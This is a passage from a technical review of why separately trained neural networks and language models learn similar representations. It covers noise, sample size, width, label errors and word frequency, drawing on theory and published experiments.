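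Each list equals the teacher's weights plus an error, which is largest in directions where the student's inputs varied little. Suppose the inputs vary by only 0.01 in some direction and noise has shifted the targets by 0.1 along with them. To fit those targets, the student must get the weight wrong by 10. Umar and Laio average this effect over all directions with a standard result about large random matrices. With *α* = *n*/*d* for the number of samples per dimension and SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio, the correlation between the two students is

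$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{if } \alpha > 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha\,\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if } \alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

Above one sample per dimension, this is the earlier formula without shared error, where *S* is the variance of the teacher's weights and *E* is the noise variance divided by *α* − 1. Below one sample per dimension, the formula has an extra factor *α*. A student with few examples learns nothing about the directions its examples don't cover, and two students with different examples miss different directions.

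The derivation uses two assumptions: the first layer becomes as simple as described above, and both students' inputs vary along the same main directions. The second is not generally true of two random samples, but it seems harmless because the same correlation between the two lists of weights follows without it. Umar and Laio also simulated networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and the averages over 50 runs matched the theory.

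The next table uses a signal variance of 5 and a noise variance of 1, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The neighbour score is Umar and Laio's measure of alignment, which measures how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. Here it depends only on the correlation *ρ* and equals −½ ln(1 − *ρ*²) − ½*ρ*². The test error is the average squared error on new examples, including the noise in their targets.

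| Samples per dimension | Agreement (*ρ*) | Correlation with teacher | Neighbour score | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.000 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 10.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.003 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.25 |

Agreement rises to a peak of 0.42 at about 0.7 samples per dimension, falls to zero at exactly one sample per dimension, and then rises towards 1. The zero is at the interpolation threshold, where the network has as many weights as training examples and can only just fit them exactly. Only one set of weights fits all the targets there, noise included, and those weights are usually very large. With fewer examples, many sets fit, and training from small weights finds one of the smallest. With more examples, no set fits every target, and the noise begins to average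 out.

At this signal-to-noise ratio, the collapse is hardly visible in the neighbour score, because correlations below 0.5 carry almost no information about nearest neighbours. The collapse is larger with cleaner data. At a ratio of 100, agreement reaches 0.82 at 0.9 samples per dimension and still drops to zero at one. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and image classifiers, though agreement there did not fall to zero.

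The students in the theorem share no error, because each has its own inputs and noise. If both learned from the same examples, they would arrive at the same weights and agree perfectly, however noisy the examples were. At 1.1 samples per dimension, their agreement would be 1 instead of 0.33, but each student's correlation with the teacher would still be only 0.58.

### Can agreement change while test error stays the same?

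Umar and Laio conclude that better performance doesn't necessarily come with more aligned representations. Part of their evidence is that, above one sample per dimension, networks with different signal-to-noise ratios had the same test error but different agreement. This depends on how they changed the ratio. In that range, the error formula in their appendix reduces to

$$\text{test error} = \sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

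where *σ<sub>ε</sub>*² is the variance of the noise. The strength of the signal doesn't appear. The errors can therefore be equal only if the noise stayed fixed and the signal became stronger, which the paper never says outright. With two samples per dimension, the two ways of raising the ratio from 1 to 5 give different results:

| Change | Signal variance | Noise variance | Agreement | Test error | Test error as share of target variance |
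|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Stronger signal | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Less noise | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 33% |

Removing noise, which resembles cleaning a dataset, raises agreement and lowers error. Strengthening the signal leaves the absolute error unchanged but lowers it relative to the target's variance. The network initially predicts no better than one that always outputs zero, but with the stronger signal its error is a third of the target's variance. So this evidence does not count against the idea that cleaner data makes models both better and more alike.

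Even without shared error, agreement can rise while predictions get worse. In the previous table, students with 0.9 samples per dimension agree more than students with 0.2, yet their test error is twice as large. Their weights point in a better direction but are much too large, because they have fitted the noise. The comparison of representations ignores the overall size of the weights, but test error depends on it.

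### More data and the same function

Bayesian statistics offers a more general argument for why larger datasets make models agree. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters. With each example, it raises the probability of settings that predicted the example well and lowers the probability of the others. If one setting's average log-probability per example is 0.01 higher than another's, the odds in its favour grow by about 1% per example, or by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 examples.

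With enough data, almost all the probability ends up on the settings that come closest to the true distribution of the data. This is called posterior concentration. Two learners with different samples from the same source will therefore concentrate on the same function, and *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues that their representations will align as a direct result.

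This requires both models to have enough capacity to express that function. A model that is too small will converge to the best approximation it can express. According to the paper's "disunion theorem", models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, and the separation between them grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. So more data can make a large and a small model agree less. This fits the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

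The "true distribution" in this argument is the distribution of the training data, including its mistakes. If 3% of wolf photographs on the web are labelled "husky", every learner with unlimited web data will assign a 3% probability to the label "husky" for a wolf photograph. More data therefore removes *E* but not this part of *B*.

Shared error can also come from the learners themselves, even if their data are independent and clean. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) considers a choice between a simple but inaccurate solution and a complex but accurate one. A Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution as long as

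$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{-\Delta\ell}$$

where *n* is the number of examples, Δ*λ* is the difference in complexity and −Δ*ℓ* is how much lower the accurate solution's average error is. If the complexity differs by 50 and the error by 0.01, the switch comes at about 54,500 examples. Two models with 20,000 examples each would then agree on the inaccurate solution, and a model with 100,000 examples would disagree with both. A rise in the amount of data can thus break up an agreement between weak models before it produces one between strong models.

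Real networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which slightly adjusts a single set of parameters after each small batch of examples, whereas Bayesian learning keeps probabilities for all possible parameters. *You Are What You Eat* treats the similarity between the two processes as a hypothesis, with some evidence that networks also move from simple to accurate solutions during training.

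### The same outputs from different representations

Posterior concentration is about what a model computes, but two models can compute nearly the same thing with quite different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that have one vector for each input and one for each possible answer. An answer is more probable when its vector has a larger inner product with the input's vector. Many image classifiers and language models work this way.

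If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, and their vectors use all available dimensions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. But this transformation can stretch some directions more than others, which changes CKA and can change which inputs are nearest neighbours.

If the probabilities are only almost the same, even the linear relationship can disappear. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by rearranging the vectors for the answers. In a small example of their construction, two models classify pictures as dog, wolf, trout or truck with two numbers per picture:

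| Direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| North | dog | dog |
| East | wolf | trout |
| South | trout | wolf |
| West | truck | truck |

Suppose every picture's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for the correct answer. If the answer vectors have length 10, both models give the correct answer a probability of more than 99.99%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is about 0.0005 between the models, and it falls to about 0.00000004 if the answer vectors have length 20. But the dog is opposite the trout in model A and opposite the wolf in model B, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

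This works because the divergence hardly depends on very small probabilities. The models disagree about whether "wolf" or "trout" is the more likely label for a picture of a dog, but both labels are so improbable that the disagreement barely affects the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, that is sensitive to such differences. They prove that if two models are close by this measure, their representations are close to a linear transformation of each other.

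The problem also occurs in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found trained models that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. The construction seems less of a threat to agreement between language models, because many words can plausibly come next in a text. When several answers have sizeable probabilities, two models with nearly equal outputs have less freedom to rearrange those answers.

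Something in training must therefore favour some representations over equally good ones. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows what this could be in linear networks with many layers. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse changes the representation between them but not the output, so almost all of the best solutions are not aligned with each other. But SGD moves in finite steps and uses only a few examples at a time, which has roughly the same effect as a small penalty on solutions with large gradients. Among all solutions with the same output, this penalty selects one representation, up to rotation and scale. The proof covers networks of different widths and depths, even when the two networks receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs.

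Here, alignment requires some data noise and comes from none of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. At a perfect solution, the only remaining gradients come from random errors in the training targets. Without these errors, the penalty would be zero for every such solution, so training would not favor any of them. This doesn't contradict Umar and Laio, because Ziyin and Chuang assume that both networks have already learned the correct function, so the noise causes no estimation error.

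Perfect alignment is also fragile in their theory. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks it, as do features available to only one of the networks. When training is idealised as infinitely small steps on the whole dataset, the final representation depends on the random starting weights. Umar and Laio's student networks largely avoid this by starting from small weights.

### How model size affects the errors

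If the capacity hypothesis is right, larger networks have less approximation error, which Bangachev and colleagues count as part of a model's bias. The effect on agreement depends on which models are compared. Two small networks of the same design are likely to share much of their approximation error, which raises their agreement. Small networks of different designs may fail in different ways, which would lower theirs. Increasing size should therefore help agreement most between different designs, and could reduce it within one design if nothing else changed.

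Random starting weights are another source of error, mostly independent between networks. Greater width may reduce this error. As a rough calculation, if the random part of a similarity score is an average over many independently initialised units, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of units. If a network were four times as wide, *E* would fall from 1 to 0.25, and with *S* = 1 and *B* = 0, agreement would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Units in a trained network are not independent, so the real effect may be smaller. But in synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks had more similar representations, and their output distributions were closer and varied less from one pair of networks to another.

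In the theory of Bangachev and colleagues, more dimensions also reduce the other part of the bias by leaving more room for nearly perpendicular attribute directions. In the dictionaries that they extracted from models, the directions were closer to perpendicular when the representations had more dimensions, but the representations themselves did not show this pattern. On this account, a wider model could agree more with others even if it learned from the same data and had just as much estimation error.

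The formula in Umar and Laio's theorem does not include the number of hidden units, *k*, because the first layer of a linear student ends up with a single direction however wide it is.

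## Controlled experiments on label noise, sample size and network width

Released models differ in size, design and training data. To separate the effects of these factors, researchers train small networks in pairs or groups, vary one factor and measure how alignment changes. Shared training data also matters, because two networks trained on the same examples can learn the same errors from them.

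Umar and Laio ran the most direct tests of the noise explanation. Their theorem covers linear students. They then trained pairs of nonlinear networks, giving each network its own examples and its own noise.

### Predicting one network's neighbours from another's

In the linear theory, the neighbour score, or conditional copula entropy, follows directly from the correlation between the students. For nonlinear networks, one has to estimate it from test inputs. For each input, one finds its nearest neighbour in network A, ranks all the other inputs by their distance from the original input in network B, and records the neighbour's rank. Most of these ranks are low if the networks are aligned, while every rank is equally likely if the networks have nothing in common.

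To get a single number, Umar and Laio divide the possible ranks into *M* equal bins, where *M* is about the square root of the number of test inputs, and compute

$$\text{score} = \ln M + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of neighbours whose rank falls into bin *i*. The score is 0 if all bins have equal shares and ln *M* if every neighbour lands in the first bin. With 10,000 test inputs there are 100 bins, so the maximum is 4.6. If half of the neighbours land in the first bin and the rest scatter evenly over all 100, the score is 1.6.

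This measure is less sensitive to rank changes among the closest inputs than neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. The first bin holds the 100 closest inputs, so a neighbour that drops from first place to eightieth doesn't lower the score.

The score can also depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose network A separates breeds of dog and network B only separates dogs from cats. Two poodles that are close in A are also close in B, but the nearest neighbour of a poodle in B may be a greyhound, which A places further away. A then predicts B better than B predicts A. CKA gives the same value in both directions. Umar and Laio also avoid it because it measures linear correspondences, whereas the representations in deep networks can lie on strongly curved surfaces.

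### Less noise and more data

The first nonlinear experiment kept the task and the 200 input dimensions from the linear theory. The students had 20 hidden ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative, and so had 4,000 first-layer weights. Averaged over 50 runs, alignment was higher when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, whether there were fewer training examples than weights or more. As the number of examples grew, alignment dropped to a sharp minimum near 4,000, where the test error peaked, and then recovered.

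Agreement between linear networks with the same 200 inputs is lowest at 200 examples, because a linear network can only compute one weighted sum of its inputs. The ReLU network can fit the noise in about 20 times as many examples. The effect of more data depends on how much the network can memorise, so at just under 4,000 examples, adding data makes linear networks agree more but can make ReLU networks agree less.

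Umar and Laio then trained pairs of identical convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 weights each, on non-overlapping sets of 100 to 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Before training, they replaced a set share of the labels with random ones. Since the two networks were trained on different images, their label errors were independent. They compared the networks at the layer just before the output.

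Networks trained with less label noise were better aligned on both sides of the interpolation threshold. As the number of training photographs increased, alignment first fell and then rose, with its minimum near the threshold. A simpler network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave similar results. Even without added noise, the test error on CIFAR-10 had a small peak, which Umar and Laio suggest may come from mistakes in the dataset's original labels.

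This is good evidence that independent errors lower alignment and that removing them raises it. But both networks in each pair started from the same random weights. After training on only 100 photographs, they may still have resembled their common starting point, and part of the later fall in alignment could come from their moving away from it. Label noise may lower alignment partly in the same way, since fitting wrong labels probably requires larger changes to the weights. Independently built models don't have a common starting point, so the experiment also leaves out one source of their disagreement.

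### When networks learn the same wrong labels

Networks that learn from the same wrong labels might agree on the mistakes. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained groups of ten networks on the same noisy labels, with different starting weights, and varied the width. They used 4,000 digits from MNIST and all 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10. They compared networks using information imbalance, which is based on how closely an image's nearest neighbour in one network ranks, on average, among its neighbours in the other. It is 0 if the neighbours match perfectly and about 1 if the networks are unrelated.

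With noisy labels, widening the networks improved the match, then worsened it near the interpolation threshold, then improved it again. Test error followed almost the same curve. In very wide networks, the hidden layers predicted each other's neighbours almost perfectly at every noise level. With moderate noise, they also matched the hidden layers of networks trained on clean labels.

The output layer behaved differently. Its logits, the ten numbers (one per class) that a classifier converts into probabilities, matched between wide networks when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, the logits differed even though all the networks had learned the same wrong labels, and the size of the difference depended on the noise level.

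A likely reason is that random label errors follow no rule that applies to other images. If one cat is labeled "truck", one network may apply that label to a few similar cats and another network to different ones. Networks trained on the same wrong labels then make different errors on new images.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of shuffled labels. All ten fitted their training labels almost perfectly. To compare two layers, Morcos and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible between the two layers. They averaged these correlations, giving more weight to sums that account for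 more of the layer's activity.

The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike. Those trained on shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels, although they had memorised the same answers. Outputs were nearly identical within each group on the training images, but only the networks trained on true labels produced similar outputs on test images.

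These results indicate that random label mistakes act mostly like independent error, even when every network trains on the same mislabeled examples, because the mistakes follow no rule that a network could learn. Removing them should therefore raise alignment even between models that learn from the same web pages. Networks can, however, learn a systematic mistake, such as labeling wolves "husky", and will then agree on it for new photographs.

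Umar and colleagues found that a little label noise could make representations more informative in networks too small to memorise the training set. The hidden layers of networks trained with this noise predicted those of networks trained on clean labels slightly better than the reverse. Umar and colleagues explain this by the known tendency of noise to regularise training, or discourage overfitting. The advantage reversed in larger networks.

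The near-perfect match between very wide hidden layers may be weak evidence about what they learned. Umar and colleagues also compared trained networks with random features, which are hidden layers whose weights stay at their random starting values. In very wide networks, the hidden layers trained on clean labels and the random features predicted each other's neighbours well. A wide random layer roughly preserves which inputs are close to each other, so two wide networks can agree because both still reflect which images have similar pixels. Experiments on width therefore need an untrained network as a baseline.

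A classifier built on the random features of an untrained network recognised digits better than one built on the representations of networks trained on completely random labels. Strong label noise therefore removed useful information that the networks had at the start.

### Sample size and training time in earlier work

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, studied the similarity of two networks by joining parts of them. An image passes through the lower layers of network B, a simple trainable layer, and then the upper layers of network A. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of A. If the penalty is close to zero, the lower layers of B are a good substitute for those of A.

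The experiment tested what Bansal and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations and better networks learn better versions of them. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights passed the test, with penalties of at most about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

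The experiments on resources were more informative:

| Factor | Settings | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 | lower layers trained on 25,000 improved the network trained on 10,000 |
| Training time | 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data | lower layers from longer training improved the network stopped at 80 |
| Width | 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard | lower layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the reverse |
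| Random labels | 10%, 50% and 100% | the first half of the layers worked as well as clean ones, except at 100% |

The lower layers of a network trained on more images worked better with a weaker network's upper layers than the weaker network's own lower layers did. This is what one would expect if both networks had learned the same signal and the stronger one had less error. The stronger network could have learned features that the weaker network's upper layers were unable to use, in which case the combination would have performed worse.

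Training on fewer images also harmed the middle layers most. Bansal and colleagues trained about half of a network's layers, at the bottom and the top, on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within two to three percentage points of that of a network trained entirely on the full dataset. Estimation error therefore varies between layers, and the measured effect of more data can depend on which layer researchers compare.

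By contrast, CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 in some layers. Bansal and colleagues argue that CKA counts all the variation in a layer, including variation that is useless for the task. Adding 1,000 random units to a layer would lower its CKA with other networks, but a stitching layer could ignore them. Both results are compatible with a common signal under different amounts of noise.

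However, a low stitching penalty is weak evidence that two representations are the same. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed the output of late layers in one small network into much earlier positions in another and still reached high accuracy. That output is normally more processed than what the receiving layers would get from their own network, so Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the stitching layer finds a different representation that leads to the same answer, rather than reproducing the expected one. Stitching also doesn't directly measure whether two networks have the same nearest neighbours.

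Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used no labels. They trained networks to take a patch from the top half of a CIFAR-10 image and pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other images. They trained five pairs of networks for each dataset size and compared them with a form of canonical correlation analysis. Similarity rose with dataset size and over the course of training.

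Roeder and colleagues did not see the dip that Umar and Laio later found, but their task had no wrong labels to memorise, and their measure, unlike Umar and Laio's, is unaffected by any stretching of the representation. They could also have missed a narrow dip between the dataset sizes they tested. In both studies, once there was enough data, adding more examples made networks more alike.

### Network width

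Morcos and colleagues also varied the number of filters, the convolutional equivalent of units, in groups of five networks. Wider networks had more similar representations. Comparing larger layers can inflate canonical correlations, so they always used a random sample of 128 filters from the final layer. Across pairs of networks, test accuracy correlated at −0.96 with the distance between representations. But width affected both accuracy and distance, so the correlation doesn't show that either one causes the other.

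Networks with similar accuracy also didn't always learn the same solution. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design with different starting weights and learning rates (the size of the adjustment after each batch), and the networks fell into five clusters.

A year later, Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA. As networks became wider, the CKA between separately trained networks approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend when they increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. They kept the representation at 64 numbers, so its size can't explain the increase in similarity.

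Kornblith and colleagues found that networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network. If narrow networks were the same signal plus independent noise, Spearman's result implies that they would be more similar to the widest network. Narrow networks must therefore have something in common that the widest network lacks, most likely a shared approximation error.

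Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike in synthetic experiments, where they had complete control over the data. The inputs were random points in a plane, and each point's label depended on its angle, like slices of a pie. They trained 20 networks with two-dimensional representations for each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept only those with more than 90% accuracy. Nearly all the networks passed, so the result doesn't depend on a few failures among the narrow ones.

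Even a fairly large network trained on real images could arrange the classes differently from one run to the next. Nielsen and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer image network twice on CIFAR-10, again with two-dimensional representations. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between the two runs was only 0.55. Two dimensions leave little room for ten classes, so such differences may be less common in ordinary networks with hundreds of dimensions.

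The training data stayed the same in these width experiments, so cleaner or larger datasets can't explain the rise in alignment. Width may still change how much the noise in the data affects a representation, as Umar and colleagues' curves suggest. It may also reduce the influence of the random starting weights. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

### From small networks to language models

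*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) offers the closest comparison with language models. It uses Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, it compares five models that differ only in their random seeds. It measures agreement as the negative of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word).

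| Training steps | What the models learn | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | very little; all tokens have nearly equal probabilities | almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | how common each token is, regardless of context | rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | how to use context | falls sharply |
| from 2,000 | how to use context better | rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

The models' predictions kept improving even while agreement was falling. All of them first learned the same simple but inaccurate solution, then each began to improve on it in its own way. Agreement among the smallest models never recovered, and they ended up about as far apart as they had started. A family of models trained to fill in missing words showed a similar fall and slow recovery in agreement.

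This fall in agreement is probably not the dip that Umar and Laio found, which comes where the number of examples roughly equals the number of parameters. The largest Pythia models in the study have 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, so that dip should come much later in their training, but agreement fell at about the same step for all sizes.

Fehlauer and colleagues changed model size and training time but not data quality, so their results support a role for capacity and provide little evidence about noise. They measured predictions, which can be similar even if representations differ. They also caution that the gradual increase in the learning rate early in training may have affected the phases.

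The experiments on label noise are even further from current practice. Language models are trained without separate labels, and much of the noise in web text follows patterns, such as repeated advertisements, copied errors and bad machine translations. A large model can learn to predict such text as a separate type, perhaps without much damage to how it represents other text. Patterned noise is also more likely than random labels to lead models to make the same errors.

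Umar and Laio's score also makes the comparison harder because it depends on nearest neighbours, where released language models agree least. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models on web text. They found that the models' distances between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs.

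The dip may not occur in large language models. The small networks passed through their data many times and had enough capacity to fit the noise near the threshold. Language models usually train on many tokens per parameter and make few passes through the data, so they have less opportunity to memorise all of it. In the linear theory, once there are many examples per dimension, doubling the data raises agreement about as much as halving the noise variance. But the number of tokens per parameter is an average over the whole dataset. For a rare word such as "quokka", even a model trained on a trillion tokens may still be like a network trained on very little data.

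## Evidence from word frequency

A language model's training set contains the word "house" far more often than "quokka", and the same network processes both. If models disagree mainly because they were trained on too few examples, two models should agree more about common words than rare ones. Comparing words within one pair of models holds constant the models' width, design and objective, which usually differ between strong and weak models.

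### Common and rare words in the same models

Bangachev and colleagues tested this with six language models and six text-embedding models. They took the most common English words from wordfreq, a public library of general word frequencies, and gave each word to the models without a surrounding sentence. They measured alignment among the 500 most common words, then repeated the measurement, moving the window down the list by 250 words each time. Their main score was neighbour overlap with ten neighbours. All windows are the same size, so the overlap expected by chance is always 10/499, or 0.02, and can't create a trend.

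Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was consistently higher for common words. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a straight line of the form

$$\text{alignment} \approx a - \frac{b}{\sqrt{f}}$$

where *f* is the average frequency of the words in a window and *a* and *b* are constants. On such a line, words that are 100 times rarer fall ten times as far below the ceiling *a*. Bangachev and colleagues report a consistently good fit. The relationship was nearly straight for seven of the eight measures they tried, including CKA. The exception was a form of canonical correlation analysis that keeps only ten dimensions.

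The researchers checked two other explanations for the trend. Models split many rare words into several tokens, which could make those words harder to represent, so they repeated the test with words that are a single token in every model. The most common words include many function words, such as "the" and "of", so they also repeated it with one part of speech at a time. The trend persisted in both cases.

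The trend was somewhat weaker between two language models or between two text-embedding models, though still strong for neighbour overlap. These comparisons exclude pairs from the same family, whose errors are correlated, but models from different families may also learn from many of the same web pages. If they share some errors on rare words, their agreement would fall less as words become rarer, which may explain the weaker trend. Comparing the excluded pairs could have tested this, because the noise explanation predicts an even flatter trend for them.

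The exclusion did not cover pairs in which the two models were of different types. Two of the text-embedding models, F2LLM-1.7B and F2LLM-4B, have the same size, depth, width and number of training tokens as the two Qwen3 language models in the test, which suggests that the F2LLM models were built from the Qwen3 models. Four of the 36 mixed pairs may therefore also contain related models.

### Does the error follow a square-root law?

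Bangachev and colleagues see the straight line as a sign of ordinary sampling error. The error in an average of *n* independent observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a word that is four times as common should have half the error. However, an alignment score may change at a different rate from the errors behind it. The rates below follow from the formulas for independent error and are not experimental results.

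For a correlation, what matters is the variance of the error, which shrinks as 1/*n*. If the signal has variance *S* and the error has variance *c*/*n*, the correlation falls short of 1 by

$$1 - \frac{S}{S + c/n} = \frac{c}{Sn + c}$$

For large *n* this is close to *c*/(*Sn*), so four times as many examples cut the shortfall to a quarter.

Neighbour overlap falls only when an error moves a word across the cutoff between tenth and eleventh place. If the errors in the similarity scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the words likely to cross are those within roughly *σ* of the cutoff, and their number is proportional to *σ*. With *k* neighbours and *ρ* candidates per unit of similarity near the cutoff, two models with independent errors lose a share of about *ρσ*/(*k*√*π*) of their common neighbours. This share shrinks as 1/√*n* because *σ* does.

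The next table assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 for the signal and two candidates per 0.01 of similarity near the line.

| Examples | *σ* | Correlation | Shortfall | Neighbour overlap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 0.02 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4*n* | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 16*n* | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Neighbour overlap should therefore follow the square-root line. CKA behaves more like a correlation between two tables of similarities, so its shortfall should follow 1/*f*. Yet CKA was also nearly linear in 1/√*f*.

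The most likely reason is that the two rates are hard to distinguish with this kind of fit. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so 1/*f* grows with the rank and 1/√*f* with the square root of the rank. Over evenly spaced windows that start at the top of the list, a straight line through the square root of the rank explains about 96% of the variance in the rank itself, so a score that followed 1/*f* would still look almost perfectly straight on the square-root scale. Neighbouring windows also share half their words, which makes every curve look smoother. Estimating the exponent from the data would be more informative than fixing it in advance.

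The size of the training sets is a bigger problem for the sampling explanation. According to Bangachev and colleagues, the Llama models in their test were trained on nine trillion tokens. A word that makes up one in 100,000 words of English would occur tens of millions of times in such a dataset. The average of 50 million independent observations has an error of only 1/7,000 of the spread of a single observation, which seems far too small to rearrange a word's neighbours. Perhaps the occurrences are far from independent, since web text is repetitive, or training extracts little from each one. If neither is true, common words must differ from rare ones in something besides the number of examples.

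The slopes of the lines could be a better test. Nomic-Embed-v1.5, one of the text-embedding models, was trained on only 60 billion tokens, while F2LLM-4B was trained on 36 trillion. If sampling error were the cause and its constant were the same in all models, the line for Llama and Nomic should be about 11 times as steep as the line for Llama and F2LLM.

### Training again on the same text

Before large language models, researchers mostly used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Several studies tested whether these vectors stay the same when training is repeated, and their results conflict on how a word's frequency affects this.

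In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) ran word2vec, a popular embedding method, ten times on the same text with different random seeds. They measured each word's stability by how much its ten nearest neighbours overlapped between runs. Rare words were mostly unstable and very common words mostly stable, but the stability of medium-frequency words varied widely.

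They then tried to predict the stability of 2,521 words from properties of the words, the training texts and the methods. Together these properties explained 30.1% of the variance, with or without frequency, and frequency alone explained only 0.8%. Part of speech mattered more, with numerals keeping 47% of their neighbours on average and punctuation marks only 22%.

A later paper, *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (Borah, Barman and Awekar, 2021), compared three methods on four collections of text and found that average stability rose with frequency but varied widely among words of similar frequency. It also cites an earlier study of English fiction and German texts in which words of medium frequency were the least stable. By contrast, *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2020)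 cites work by Pierrejean and Tanguy in which the rarest and the most common words varied most.

Most of this research tests estimation error poorly because the embeddings were trained on the same text and so share much of that error. The runs differ only in their random starting values and training order, and there is no strong reason to expect the effects of these differences to depend on word frequency.

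Rettenmeier's master's thesis *Word Embeddings* (2020) separates the two sources of disagreement by training some embeddings on the same Wikipedia articles in a different order and others on random resamples of the articles. It compares three methods in seven languages and measures how much a word's similarities to all other words change, rather than counting neighbours. For word2vec on English Wikipedia, a similarity typically changed by about 0.03 after reshuffling and about 0.06 after resampling.

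Reshuffling the articles alone caused nearly the same instability for common and rare words. Resampling them added instability, and the added amount was smaller for more frequent words in word2vec and in GloVe, a method based on counts of co-occurring words. This was not the case in fastText, which builds a word's vector from short sequences of letters. Rettenmeier suggests that a rare word in fastText benefits from other words that contain the same sequences, so its own frequency matters less. The sampling explanation predicts this pattern. Language models also build rare words from shared pieces, so the single-token control in the newer experiment is important.

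Burdick and colleagues drew sets of 500,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and varied the share of sentences that all the sets had in common from 10% to 60%. The more sentences the sets shared, the more stable the embeddings were. Since the sets were all the same size, the embeddings did not have more data to learn from, so they were probably more stable because they shared more of their errors.

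They also found that embeddings were less stable in languages with more prefixes and suffixes. They think the methods may treat the different forms of a word inconsistently. Scarce data could also contribute, because if "walk", "walked" and "walking" each get their own vector, each vector is trained on fewer examples.

### Individual words and averages

Frequency explained less than 1% of the variance when Wendlandt and colleagues predicted the stability of individual words, but it nearly fit a straight line when Bangachev and colleagues averaged over windows of 500 words. The averaging is one reason for the difference. Suppose the average overlap differs between windows with a standard deviation of 0.05, and single words vary around their window's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Frequency can then explain at most 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.2²), or about 6%, of the variance between individual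 words. Averaging over 500 words cancels out most of the individual variation, which raises this limit to about 97%.

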